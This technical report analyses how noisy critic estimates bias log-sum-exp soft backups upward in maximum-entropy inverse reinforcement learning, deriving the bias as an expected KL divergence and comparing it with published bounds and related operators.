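# Overestimation bias from log-sum-exp backups in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

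## Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and its planning step

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent wants from a record of what it did. It expresses those wants as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour with a high total score. Engineers use IRL for tasks that people perform easily but struggle to score, such as driving, and economists use closely related methods to estimate preferences from choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application, a model of route preferences in Google Maps with 360 million parameters, based on 110 million trips.

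Maximum-entropy IRL models the demonstrator as someone who favours good actions but chooses with some randomness. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls it the most popular formulation of IRL. To fit the model, an algorithm proposes a reward, then repeatedly plans under it, compares the planned behaviour with the demonstrations and adjusts the reward. The planning step takes a soft maximum, the log-sum-exp, over estimated action values, and noise in those estimates raises the result on average. This error could affect the learned reward.

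### The model of the demonstrator

A Markov decision process consists of states s, actions a, transition probabilities P(s'|s,a), a reward r(s,a) and a discount factor γ < 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm takes all of these except the reward as input, along with demonstrations, which are sequences of states and actions.

Suppose a driver commutes from home to work. She can take the ring road straight to work, or drive into town to a junction, where she takes either a bridge or a tunnel. Over 100 mornings, she takes the ring road 30 times, the bridge 60 times and the tunnel 10 times. Under one candidate reward function, the ring road has a reward of −3, the drive into town −1, the bridge −2 and the tunnel −3. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and there is no reward or penalty after she arrives. Would a driver with these rewards behave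 like this one?

The soft Bellman equations give the answer:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')]

V(s) = α log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/α)

Here the Q-value, Q(s,a), is the expected discounted reward, plus later entropy terms, from taking action a in state s and then following the soft policy. The soft value V(s) is the log-sum-exp of the Q-values in state s. The temperature α sets how random the modelled demonstrator is. The soft policy takes action a with probability

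π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α)

Setting Q(s,a) to the right-hand side of the first equation is a soft backup. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that each round of soft backups shrinks the largest gap between any two sets of Q-values by at least a factor γ, so repeated backups converge to a single solution from any starting point. (Strictly, these are the equations of maximum *causal* entropy IRL. The original maximum-entropy model coincides with it when transitions are deterministic.)

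With α = 1, the Q-values at the junction are −2 and −3, the soft value is log(e^−2 + e^−3) ≈ −1.69, and the modelled driver takes the bridge 73% of the time. At home, driving into town has a Q-value of −1 + 0.9 × (−1.69) ≈ −2.52 against −3 for the ring road, so she drives into town with probability 62%. The real driver went into town on 70 mornings and took the bridge on 60 of them, or 86%, so the candidate reward for the bridge is too low.

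One thing in that arithmetic looks odd. The junction has a soft value of −1.69, which is higher than the value of its best action. The variational form of the soft value explains the surplus:

V(s) = max over π of { E_π[Q(s,a)] + α × entropy of π in state s }

The entropy is −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero when one action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. The identity can be checked by maximizing the expression in braces, which is strictly concave in the probabilities, with a Lagrange multiplier η for the constraint that they sum to one. The first-order condition is Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s) − α − η = 0, so π(a|s) is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α), and substituting this back gives the log-sum-exp. At the junction, the average Q-value is −2.27 and the entropy is 0.58, which sum to −1.69. The soft value is at least the largest Q-value and exceeds it by at most α times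 the log of the number of actions.

The temperature α encodes an assumption about how reliably people choose the best action. Under the soft policy, the odds of choosing one action over another are exp(ΔQ/α), where ΔQ is the gap between their Q-values, so the odds of a mistake fall exponentially with the value it loses, at the same rate in every state. No action has probability zero, so no demonstration is impossible under the model, however clumsy. As α goes to 0, the demonstrator always takes the best action. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, points out that the constant 1/α can always be multiplied into the reward. In IRL, behaviour alone therefore cannot distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences. A 73:27 split at the junction implies a Q-value gap of 1 between bridge and tunnel if α =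 1, and a gap of 2 if α = 2. Analysts therefore tend to choose α before fitting the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) analyses a standard baseline in which each demonstrator has an inverse temperature 1/α, which the analyst can set beforehand from that demonstrator's declared level of suboptimality.

Economists reached the same equations from a different assumption. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the driver has a private taste shock for each option every morning, such as a wish to see the view from the bridge, and takes the action with the highest sum of Q-value and shock. Her choices are deterministic given the shocks, but they look random to the analyst, who cannot see them. Suppose the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, with scale α and mean zero. Multiplying the distribution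 functions shows that the largest of several independent Gumbel variables with the same scale is also Gumbel, and that the expected value of her best option is exactly α log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/α). The probability that she chooses action a is exactly its probability under the soft policy.

*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) sets out the equivalence for α = 1, and Kang gives a full proof that the same reward and discount factor produce the same Q-values, policy and distribution of trajectories in both models. It is therefore impossible to tell from logged states and actions which model produced them. Shocks with a nonzero mean only shift all the values by a constant.

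### The gradient of the likelihood

Let the reward r_θ depend on parameters θ, which may be a few weights or a whole neural network. The algorithm chooses θ to make the demonstrated actions likely. Gleave and Toyer weight the log-probability of the action at step t by γ^t, which makes the cancellation below exact. Writing E_D for an average over demonstrations, the objective is

L(θ) = E_D[ Σ_t γ^t log π(a_t|s_t) ] = (1/α) E_D[ Σ_t γ^t (Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_t)) ]

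Now replace each Q-value by r_θ + γ E[V(s')]. Every soft value after the first then appears twice, with a plus sign from the step before and a minus sign from its own step, and the two cancel. This leaves

L(θ) = (1/α) ( E_D[ Σ_t γ^t r_θ(s_t,a_t) ] − E[V(s_0)] )

The cancellation requires the transitions in the demonstrations to follow P, which a finite set of demonstrations does only approximately.

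The remaining work is the derivative of the soft value. Differentiating the log-sum-exp gives ∇V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) ∇Q(s,a), and the first soft Bellman equation gives ∇Q(s,a) = ∇r_θ(s,a) + γ E[∇V(s')]. Substituting one into the other, step after step, turns ∇V(s_0) into a sum of reward gradients along the path that the soft policy takes. Hence

∇L(θ) = (1/α) ( E_D[ Σ_t γ^t ∇r_θ(s_t,a_t) ] − E_π[ Σ_t γ^t ∇r_θ(s_t,a_t) ] )

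The first term sums reward gradients over the demonstrator's visits, and the second sums them over the visits of the learner, which is the soft policy for the current θ. The reward rises on actions the demonstrator takes more often than the learner and falls on actions the learner takes more often.

The real driver's discounted visits to the bridge are 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54 per morning, and the modelled driver's are 0.9 × 0.62 × 0.73 ≈ 0.41. The difference of 0.13 is the gradient with respect to the bridge's reward. Suppose the algorithm then raises this reward from −2 to −1.5. The modelled driver now takes the bridge 82% of the time at the junction. She also drives into town with probability 70%, up from 62%, because the junction's value has risen, although no reward at home has changed. Her discounted visits to the bridge rise to 0.51.

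Each gradient step requires solving a planning problem because the second term of the gradient depends on the policy at every state, which depends on the soft values, which in turn depend on all downstream rewards. When θ changes, the old visit counts are out of date. The inner loop is the step that computes a policy for the current candidate reward. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) trains a neural-network reward this way. At each iteration, the algorithm computes a reward for every state, runs value iteration until the soft values converge, uses the resulting policy and the transition model to compute expected visit counts, and backpropagates the difference between demonstrated and expected visit counts through the reward network.

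### What behaviour leaves open

Unlimited demonstrations and perfect planning would still not single out one reward. Choose any function Φ of the state and form a new reward

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[Φ(s')] − Φ(s)

The Q-values for r' are the old ones minus Φ(s). Subtracting Φ(s) from every Q-value in a state lowers the soft value there by exactly Φ(s). The next state's soft value therefore contributes −γ E[Φ(s')] to the backup, which cancels the γ E[Φ(s')] term in r'. The difference Q(s,a) − V(s) stays the same, so the soft policy does too. Adding such a term to the reward is called potential-based shaping.

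In the commute, let Φ be 1 at the junction and 0 elsewhere. The drive into town now costs 0.1 instead of 1, the bridge costs 3 instead of 2, and the tunnel costs 4 instead of 3. The modelled driver behaves exactly as before, so observing more mornings would not show whether the tunnel costs 3 or 4. For a given α, the choices at the junction do determine the difference in cost between the tunnel and the bridge.

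For fixed transition probabilities and a fixed discount factor, shaping is also the only ambiguity of this kind. Kang attributes this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002, and the version for entropy-regularised problems to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which works with general state and action spaces, adds that the reward can also change wherever the optimal policy goes with probability zero. Finite data leave much more of the reward undetermined, because many states that a demonstrator could reach never appear in the record.

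The likelihood is flat along the shaping directions, as a short lemma in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) states, so without a further rule the inferred reward can depend on where the optimiser started. Economists usually remove this freedom by fixing the reward of one anchor action in each state, often at zero. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses least squares to select a single reward from the compatible set. Either rule allows two inferred rewards to be compared, provided the same rule is applied to both. Otherwise, the rewards may differ by large amounts in every state and still be equivalent.

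The shaped and original rewards are equivalent only in that environment, because the term E[Φ(s')] depends on the transition probabilities. If a new road changes where the driver's actions lead, shaping that had no effect on the optimal policy can start to change it. Cao and colleagues use this dependence to show that demonstrations of one reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to a constant.

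### Planning with estimated values

The commute has two decision points and takes a few lines of arithmetic. According to Rawat and Rust, one full round of exact backups takes on the order of |A||S|² operations for |A| actions and |S| states. A grid with N points for each of d continuous variables has N^d states, so six variables with ten points each give a million states and about 10^12 operations per action per round. IRL repeats the whole calculation every time the reward changes.

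Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, distinguish two ways of handling the planning step. Nested methods run a full reinforcement-learning procedure after each reward update. Single-loop methods take only one or several policy-improvement steps per update, which takes less computation but leaves the policy not fully adapted to the current reward. Their own method avoids the loop by learning a Q-function directly from the demonstrations, and it runs two to three times faster than the fastest baselines on most of their maze and robotics tasks. It still has to take the log-sum-exp of a learned Q-function.

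Large environments make a table of exact Q-values impractical, so the inner loop uses a critic instead. A critic is a function approximator, usually a neural network, trained on sampled transitions to estimate Q-values. Its estimates are noisy, most obviously because of sampling. A Q-value may be based on only a few visits to a state and action, or on none, in which case the network extrapolates from similar states and actions it has seen. Random transitions add more noise, because training replaces the expectation E[V(s')] with the soft value of a single sampled next state. For a fixed Q-function this substitution is right on average, as Kang shows, but it has a variance of γ² times the variance of V(s').

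Optimisation also introduces errors. Gradient descent on a neural network stops short of the best fit, and in IRL the target changes whenever the reward does. Limited capacity is another source of error, because a network of a given size may be unable to represent the true values. This error is less like noise than the others, because more data will not average it away. It can also be large. Rawat and Rust derive a bound in which a mismatch of size ε in the Bellman equation allows an error of up to ε/(1 − γ) in the values, or 100ε at γ = 0.99. The same argument covers the soft equations because soft backups contract at the same rate.

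Some of this error is harmless. Rawat and Rust observe that adding the same constant to all the values leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and this is also true of the soft policy. Errors that vary between actions, or between the states those actions lead to, generally do change the policy. This changes the learner's visit counts, which are the second term in the likelihood gradient, and so changes the learned reward.

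## The upward bias in a single soft backup

Noise in a critic's Q-values raises the soft value on average, even when each Q-value is right on average. Take a state with two actions, both with a true Q-value of 0, and let α = 1. The true soft value is log 2 ≈ 0.693, and the soft policy takes each action half the time. Now suppose a critic misses each Q-value by +1 or −1, with equal chance and independently for the two actions. Four outcomes are equally likely:

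| Errors | Noisy soft value | Noisy soft policy |
|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | 1.693 | 50:50 |
| −1 and −1 | −0.307 | 50:50 |
| +1 and −1 | 1.127 | 88:12 |
| −1 and +1 | 1.127 | 12:88 |

The noisy soft values average 0.910, so the upward bias b(s) is 0.910 − 0.693 = 0.217. When the two errors have the same sign, they shift the soft value up or down by 1, and these shifts cancel in the average. All of the bias comes from the outcomes in which the errors have opposite signs. In those outcomes, the noisy policy takes the overestimated action 88% of the time, so the positive error affects the soft value much more than the negative one does.

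With γ = 0.9, a soft backup overestimates the Q-value of an action that always leads to this state by 0.9 × 0.217 ≈ 0.195 on average. Noise in the reward does not cause this bias, because it enters the backup linearly and averages out.

### Why the bias cannot be negative

Let the critic's estimate be Q̂(s,a) = Q(s,a) + ε(a), where the error ε(a) has mean zero. Let V̂(s) and π̂ be the soft value and soft policy computed from these estimates. The upward bias is b(s) = E[V̂(s)] − V(s).

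A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Jensen's inequality states that for any convex function f and random vector X,

E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X])

The log-sum-exp is convex in the Q-values. In its variational form, the soft value is the maximum over all policies of the average Q-value plus α times the entropy. For a fixed policy, this expression is a linear function of the Q-values plus a constant, and a maximum of such functions is convex. Applying Jensen's inequality to Q̂ then gives E[V̂(s)] ≥ V(s), so b(s) ≥ 0.

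This much is well established. *Extreme Q-Learning* (Garg, Hejna and colleagues, 2023) gives the same one-line argument for the log-sum-exp in an appendix, and *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) gives it for the hard minimum in cost-minimization problems.

The argument assumes that the estimates are unbiased. If they instead average to some other vector Q̄, the error in the expected soft value is the soft value of Q̄ minus the soft value of Q, plus a Jensen term from the noise that is still at least zero. A critic that underestimates every action's value by 1 lowers the soft value by 1, which can easily outweigh the Jensen term. The total error of a particular critic can therefore have either sign.

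### The exact size

Jensen's inequality gives a sign and no magnitude. The magnitude comes from the Bregman divergence, which measures how far a convex function rises above its own tangent. For a smooth convex f,

D(x,y) = f(y) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·(y − x)

Banerjee and colleagues showed in 2005 that the gap in Jensen's inequality, E[f(X)] − f(E[X]), equals the average Bregman divergence from the mean of X to X, a result Gruber and Buettner (2022) recall in *Uncertainty Estimates of Predictions via a General Bias-Variance Decomposition*. The equality holds because the tangent term in the divergence is linear in X and averages to zero.

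Let f be the log-sum-exp, x the true Q-values and y the noisy ones. The gradient of the log-sum-exp is the soft policy, so

D(Q,Q̂) = V̂(s) − V(s) − Σ_a π(a)(Q̂(s,a) − Q(s,a))

By the definition of the soft policy, Q(s,a) = V(s) + α log π(a) and Q̂(s,a) = V̂(s) + α log π̂(a). Substituting both makes the soft values cancel and leaves α Σ_a π(a) log(π(a)/π̂(a)). The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π̂), a standard measure of how badly π̂ serves as a stand-in for π. Averaging over the noise gives

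b(s) = α E[KL(π ‖ π̂)]

The Jensen-gap result and the gradient are published, but the substitution that turns them into a formula for soft backups is this report's own. Gruber and Buettner work with classifiers, whose raw outputs (logits) pass through the same log-sum-exp with α = 1.

In the two-action example, the divergence is zero when the errors are equal, because π̂ is still 50:50. When they differ, the divergence is ½ log(0.5/0.88) + ½ log(0.5/0.12) ≈ 0.434. The errors differ in half the outcomes, so the average divergence is 0.217, as before.

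The formula is exact for unbiased noise of any size or shape, whatever the correlations between actions. It also relates the error in the value to the error in the policy, since the bias is zero only if the noise never changes the soft policy. If d is the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities, then Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, implies that the average of d² is at most 2b(s)/α. A state with a small bias therefore has a noisy policy that is usually close to the true one. This matters for IRL because the learner's visits depend on the policy.

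### The small-noise formula

The KL formula requires the whole distribution of the noise, which nobody knows for a real critic. When the errors are small compared with α, their variances and covariances are enough to approximate the bias.

In *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion*, Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues (2026) write out the matrix of second derivatives of the log-sum-exp with a temperature. In the notation used here, it is (1/α)(diag(π) − ππᵀ). They point out that diag(π) − ππᵀ is a covariance matrix. It is the covariance of a vector that has a 1 for the action drawn from π and a 0 for every other action.

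Expanding V̂(s) to second order in the errors gives the true value V(s), a linear term Σ_a π(a)ε(a), and half the quadratic term from this matrix. The linear term averages to zero. What remains is

b(s) ≈ (1/2α) E[ Σ_a π(a) ε(a)² − (Σ_a π(a) ε(a))² ]

The expression in brackets is the variance of the error across actions, when the soft policy picks the action. If the errors of different actions are independent and action a has error variance σ_a², the cross terms vanish and

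b(s) ≈ (1/2α) Σ_a π(a)(1 − π(a)) σ_a²

This is also derived from the published second derivatives. For the two-action example, it gives ½ × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25, while the exact value is 0.217.

The formula is quadratic in the error, so doubling the standard deviation of the critic's error quadruples the bias. If a Q-value is an average of n independent samples, its error variance falls as 1/n, and so does the bias.

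The number of actions has a limited effect on the bias. With n equally good actions and a common error variance σ², the formula gives (1 − 1/n)σ²/(2α), so going from two actions to a thousand roughly doubles the bias. If the errors are Gaussian, the bias stays below σ²/(2α) at any noise level. This is because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, and averaging exp(ε(a)/α) over the noise multiplies every term in the log-sum-exp by exp(σ²/(2α²)).

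### Temperature and dominant actions

For fixed choice probabilities, the bias shrinks as the temperature rises. The two-action example isolates this effect because its true policy is 50:50 at every temperature. For general α, the four-outcome calculation gives b(s) = (α/2) log cosh(1/α).

| α | Exact bias | Small-noise formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.217 | 0.250 |
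| 0.5 | 0.331 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.465 | 2.500 |

The formula is accurate when the errors are no larger than α and useless when they are ten times as large. As α approaches 0, the exact bias levels off at 0.5, the bias of the hard maximum. At any temperature, b(s) is at most the average of the largest error in the state, because adding that error to every true Q-value gives values at least as high as the noisy ones and raises the soft value by exactly that error. In the example, the largest error is +1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, which averages 0.5, so the bias cannot exceed 0.5.

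When the true Q-values differ, the temperature also changes the policy. Lowering α concentrates the policy on the best action, which shrinks π(a)(1 − π(a)) even as 1/α grows. For two actions whose Q-values differ by Δ, the small-noise bias is largest at α ≈ 0.65Δ and falls on either side. Raising the temperature therefore does not reliably reduce the bias, and in IRL it also changes the assumption about the demonstrator that α represents.

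At the junction in the commute, where the bridge has a Q-value of −2 and the tunnel −3, independent errors of ±1 give an exact bias of 0.184 at α = 1, compared with 0.217 for two actions with equal Q-values. If the Q-values differed by 5, the soft policy would take the better action 99.3% of the time and the bias would be only 0.009. Noise in the worse action's Q-value would hardly matter because the policy would rarely take that action, and noise in the better action's Q-value would raise and lower the soft value by almost equal amounts.

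This protection lasts only as long as the errors are smaller than the gap. With the gap still at 5 but errors of ±5, the noise puts the worse action ahead by 5 one time in four, and the exact bias rises to 1.25. The small-noise formula gives only 0.17 because it uses the curvature of the log-sum-exp at the true Q-values, where one action dominates and the function is almost linear. It ignores the much stronger curvature near a tie. The formula can therefore predict a small bias for a state where the bias is large, if the critic's errors are big enough to reverse the ranking of the actions.

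Gruber and Buettner's classifier experiments show a similar pattern. They trained several kinds of classifier on many simulated datasets and measured the Jensen gap of the log-sum-exp at each point in the input space. For most kinds of classifier, the gap was high along the decision boundary, where classes are close to tied. For neural networks, it also grew along that boundary with distance from the training data. A critic, unlike a classifier, is trained on moving targets, so its gaps may differ in size, but the same function produces them.

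### Errors that all actions share

If the critic's error ε is the same for all actions in a state, the soft policy stays the same and V̂(s) = V(s) + ε, as with potential-based shaping. The soft value is noisy but correct on average, so b(s) = 0 however large the error is.

Most critics will fall somewhere between fully shared and independent errors. Split each error into a part common to all actions and a part specific to each, both with mean zero. The common part adds nothing to the bias, even if it is correlated with the specific parts. For two actions, as Gruber and Buettner show in the classification setting, the gap depends only on the difference between the two outputs. In the two-action example with a correlation of ρ between the errors, they disagree with probability (1 − ρ)/2, and the bias is

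b(s) = 0.217 × (1 − ρ)

A correlation of 0.8 between the two actions' errors cuts the bias to 0.043, and a correlation of −1, where one action's overestimate is always the other's underestimate, doubles it to 0.434. For small noise with a common variance and the same correlation ρ between every pair of actions, the general formula is also multiplied by 1 − ρ.

A neural critic's errors are probably partly shared across the actions in a state. The estimates for those actions depend on many of the same weights, so a mistake about the state's overall value will tend to shift them together. Garg and colleagues remark that shared parameters will correlate errors across states and actions in practice. The independent-error formula will then overstate the bias, perhaps by a lot, depending on the network and the data. If the demonstrations cover one action well and another hardly at all, much of the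 error in the rare action's estimate is likely not to be shared with the other.

The usual accuracy measures for a critic are therefore poor guides to b(s). Two critics with the same mean squared error can have very different biases, depending on whether they misjudge the overall value of a state or the differences between its actions. An ensemble gives a more direct measure. Gruber and Buettner train several networks, average their log-sum-exps, and subtract the log-sum-exp of their averaged outputs. On toy problems where the true gap is known, they found that ensembles with different random starting weights, or with resampled data, gave a practical approximation of it.

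The same method applies to critics if the log-sum-exp includes α, although Gruber and Buettner did not test it on them. They warn that it underestimates the gap. For small noise and n independent critics, it misses about 1/n of the bias, so five critics would recover about four fifths. The ensemble also cannot detect an error that all the critics share.

An error shared by all the actions in a state may not bias that state's soft value, but it can still bias the soft value of an earlier state. Suppose the critic's Q-values for the bridge and the tunnel are either both 1 too high or both 1 too low, with equal probability. The soft value at the junction is then noisy but unbiased. That noise puts the Q-value of driving into town off by ±0.9 and leaves the ring road's Q-value unchanged, so at home the error affects only one action. With α = 1, averaging over the two cases gives an upward bias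 of about 0.09 in the soft value at home.

### Published bounds

Few critics come with known error distributions, so a bound that assumes little about the noise is useful. *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* (2017) proves that moving the Q-values by a Euclidean distance d moves the soft policy by at most d/α. Integrating this along the line from the true Q-values to the noisy ones gives

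b(s) ≤ (1/2α) Σ_a σ_a²

for errors of any size and any correlation. In the two-action example the bound is 1, more than four times the true bias. Akbaş and colleagues prove a version based on the span of the errors, meaning the largest minus the smallest, and the same integration gives b(s) ≤ E[span²]/(8α). This bound is 0.25 in the example, and it correctly drops to zero when all actions share the same error. Both papers prove the sensitivity of the soft policy; the step to the bias is again a derivation made here.

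*Extreme Q-Learning* contains a bound explicitly labelled as one on overestimation. Garg and colleagues define the soft value with a weighted average over actions, with weights μ(a), in place of the sum. With equal weights this only subtracts α times the log of the number of actions, so the bias is the same. They assume unbiased estimates and Q-values between −Qmax and Qmax, and state that

V(s) ≤ E[V̂(s)] ≤ E_μ[Q(s,a)] + α log cosh(Qmax/α)

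The lower bound follows from Jensen's inequality, but the upper bound is false as printed. For three equally weighted actions with Q-values of 1, −1 and −1, no noise, α = 1 and Qmax = 1, the soft value is log((e + 2e^−1)/3) ≈ 0.141, which exceeds the printed bound of −0.333 + 0.434 ≈ 0.100.

The error is in a reverse form of Jensen's inequality that the proof borrows, which is missing a factor of 2 on the term for the interval's midpoint. Restoring that factor changes the last term to 2α log cosh(Qmax/α) and the bound in the counterexample to 0.534. The proof also needs the noisy estimates, as well as the true Q-values, to stay between −Qmax and Qmax.

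Even the corrected bound has limited use for b(s). It compares the noisy soft value with the plain average of the Q-values over actions, and the two differ even when the critic is perfect. The bound does not depend on the variance of the noise, so it does not shrink as the critic improves. In the two-action example it allows a bias of up to 0.868, and it would allow the same bias if the errors were ±0.01. Garg and colleagues accurately describe the bounded quantity as the overestimate relative to an expectation over actions. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2019) use another baseline in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates*. They measure the bias of the log-sum-exp against the largest true Q-value, which would make it 0.910 in the example instead of 0.217.

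## What the bias is often confused with

In the two-action example, the soft value exceeds the largest Q-value by 0.693 when the critic is perfect, and Pan and colleagues' baseline adds this surplus to the bias. The literature on soft methods uses "overestimation" for this surplus, for the bias from noise, and for several other effects, some of which have the opposite sign to b(s).

### The entropy term

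If n actions all have a Q-value of q, the soft value is α log(n exp(q/α)) = q + α log n. With ten equally good actions and α = 1, the soft value exceeds the best Q-value by about 2.3. This surplus is the entropy term in the variational form of the soft value, and more data will not shrink it.

In IRL, the soft value's surplus over the largest Q-value is not an error, because the algorithm needs the soft value. If the largest Q-value replaced V(s) in the formula for the soft policy, each of the ten equally valued actions would get a probability of 1, and the probabilities would sum to 10.

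Pan and colleagues measure the bias of the log-sum-exp, the hard maximum and an average of the Q-values weighted by the soft policy, each against the largest true Q-value. They prove that the log-sum-exp's bias is at least as high as the hard maximum's, which is at least as high as the weighted average's. This doesn't show that the log-sum-exp is more vulnerable to noise, because the ranking would be the same for a perfect critic. For any set of numbers, the weighted average is at most the maximum, and the maximum is at most the log-sum-exp. Taking expectations and subtracting the largest true Q-value from each preserves that order.

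The baseline suits their purpose, which is to find the best policy for a reward without an entropy term. For IRL, the relevant comparison is between each operator's noisy output and its own noise-free output. In the two-action example with α = 1, this changes the order:

| Operator | Without noise | Average with noise | Bias against the largest true Q-value | Bias from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
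| Weighted average | 0 | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| Hard maximum | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.693 | 0.910 | 0.910 | 0.217 |

Thrun and Schwartz (1993) analyzed the noise bias of the hard maximum in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. They considered n actions with the same true Q-value and independent errors drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. The largest of the n errors averages ε(n − 1)/(n + 1), so one backup overestimates by γε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. They show that this is the worst case. The bias is zero when the error ranges of the best and second-best actions do not overlap. They expect this to be common in games, where few moves are good, and rarer in navigation, where many actions are good.

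They also trained a simulated robot with five actions to reach a goal. With one kind of neural network, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although the largest possible final reward was 1. With their most successful approximator, learning failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above.

When the actions tie, the noise bias of the log-sum-exp is at most that of the hard maximum, because b(s) never exceeds the average of the largest error. When the actions' Q-values differ, the log-sum-exp can have the larger bias. For example, if two Q-values differ by 5 and have errors of ±1, the better action always has the higher estimate, so the hard maximum has no bias, while the log-sum-exp has a bias of 0.009.

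The entropy term may also explain an experimental result that Pan and colleagues attribute to overestimation. They tested soft Q-learning, which learns Q-values through soft backups, on a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 1 in the far corner and γ = 0.9. At α = 0.01 it did much worse than ordinary Q-learning. The goal is at least 18 moves away, so its reward is worth at most 0.9^17 ≈ 0.167 at the start. If the agent has four moves in each cell, wandering forever earns an entropy bonus of 0.01 × log 4 / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 0.139. An agent with exact soft values would therefore only weakly prefer heading to the goal. Noise in the value estimates may have worsened performance, but it isn't needed to explain the result.

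### The Boltzmann-weighted average

The weighted average in the table is Σ_a π(a|s)Q(s,a), where π is the soft policy. It is often called the "softmax" operator, and the term usually has this meaning in papers that describe softmax as reducing overestimation.

*Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (Song, Parr and Carin, 2019) gives a strong defence of backups that use a softmax-weighted average of Q-values. Researchers had distrusted these backups since 1996, when Littman showed that they can fail to be a contraction, so they may not converge to a single solution. Song and colleagues prove that when all actions have the same true Q-value, the weighted average overestimates by no more than the hard maximum does, and that its overestimation grows as the temperature falls. The first result holds because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it.

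They also claim that the reduction is at least δ exp(−δ/α)/n, where δ is the largest gap between Q-values that ever occurs, but this bound is wrong as stated. In the two-action example, δ = 2 and the formula gives 0.135, but the actual reduction is 0.500 − 0.381 = 0.119. The proof wrongly assumes that the largest gap occurs in every draw of the noise. Pan and colleagues found a similar mistake in the proof of a separate claim about how fast the operator approaches the hard maximum.

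Song and colleagues took a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural critic trained with the hard maximum, and changed only the operator in its training target. They kept the same exploration rule and ran five random seeds on each of six Atari games. They also tested mellowmax, which is the log-sum-exp minus α log n. For both soft operators, they tried three temperatures and reported the best scores.

| Game | Hard maximum | Weighted average | Mellowmax |
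|---|---|---|---|
| Q*Bert | 8,332 | 11,307 | 11,776 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2,369 | 2,857 | 2,459 |
| Crazy Climber | 90,923 | 106,422 | 99,601 |
| Breakout | 255 | 346 | 356 |
| Asterix | 197 | 8,868 | 11,204 |
| Seaquest | 4,090 | 8,067 | 6,476 |

The weighted average also produced lower Q-values than the DQN, which Song and colleagues take to confirm that it reduces overestimation. This is weaker evidence than the scores, because the weighted average is below the maximum even without noise. The average can also be too low. When they combined it with a double estimator on Seaquest, the score was 272 at their highest temperature, compared with 5,695 with the hard maximum.

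Their proof does not carry over to the log-sum-exp, because the log-sum-exp is never below the largest Q-value. The log-sum-exp does have a smaller noise bias than the hard maximum when actions tie, but for a different reason. Pan and colleagues show that the log-sum-exp minus the weighted average equals α times the entropy of the soft policy. With tied actions, that entropy is log n without noise and at most log n with it. Noise therefore tends to reduce the entropy term, which offsets part of the rise in the weighted average. Consistent with this, Song and colleagues found in a simulation with normally distributed errors on tied actions that mellowmax overestimated less than the weighted average did. Mellowmax is the log-sum-exp minus α log n, and subtracting that constant does not change b(s), so their result also applies to the soft value.

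When the actions do not tie, the log-sum-exp and the weighted average can have biases of opposite sign. Unlike the log-sum-exp, the weighted average is not convex, and small errors bias it downward when there are two actions whose Q-values differ by more than about 2.4α. With a gap of 5, errors of ±1 and α = 1, the bias is −0.020 for the weighted average and +0.009 for the log-sum-exp.

Replacing the soft value with the weighted average of Q-values would invalidate the derivation of the likelihood gradient in maximum-entropy IRL. That derivation relies on the soft value's gradient being the average of the Q-value gradients under the soft policy. The weighted average has a different gradient because changing a Q-value also changes the weights.

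### Sampling from continuous actions

When actions are continuous, as steering angles are, the sum in the soft value becomes an integral, α log ∫ exp(Q(s,a)/α) da. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) warns that this integral can become intractable, and estimates of it very noisy, as the number of action dimensions grows. Algorithms therefore often estimate it from N sampled actions. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) averages exp(Q/α) over actions drawn near a known safe policy and takes the logarithm, which gives a soft value with weighted actions. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) draws actions from a learned distribution and divides each term by the density of the action drawn, so the average estimates the unweighted integral.

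In both cases the average inside the logarithm is unbiased, but its logarithm is too low on average. This follows from Jensen's inequality because the logarithm is concave, and it produces underestimation instead of overestimation. If c is the standard deviation of a single term divided by its mean, and N is the number of terms averaged, a second-order expansion gives an error of about −αc²/(2N).

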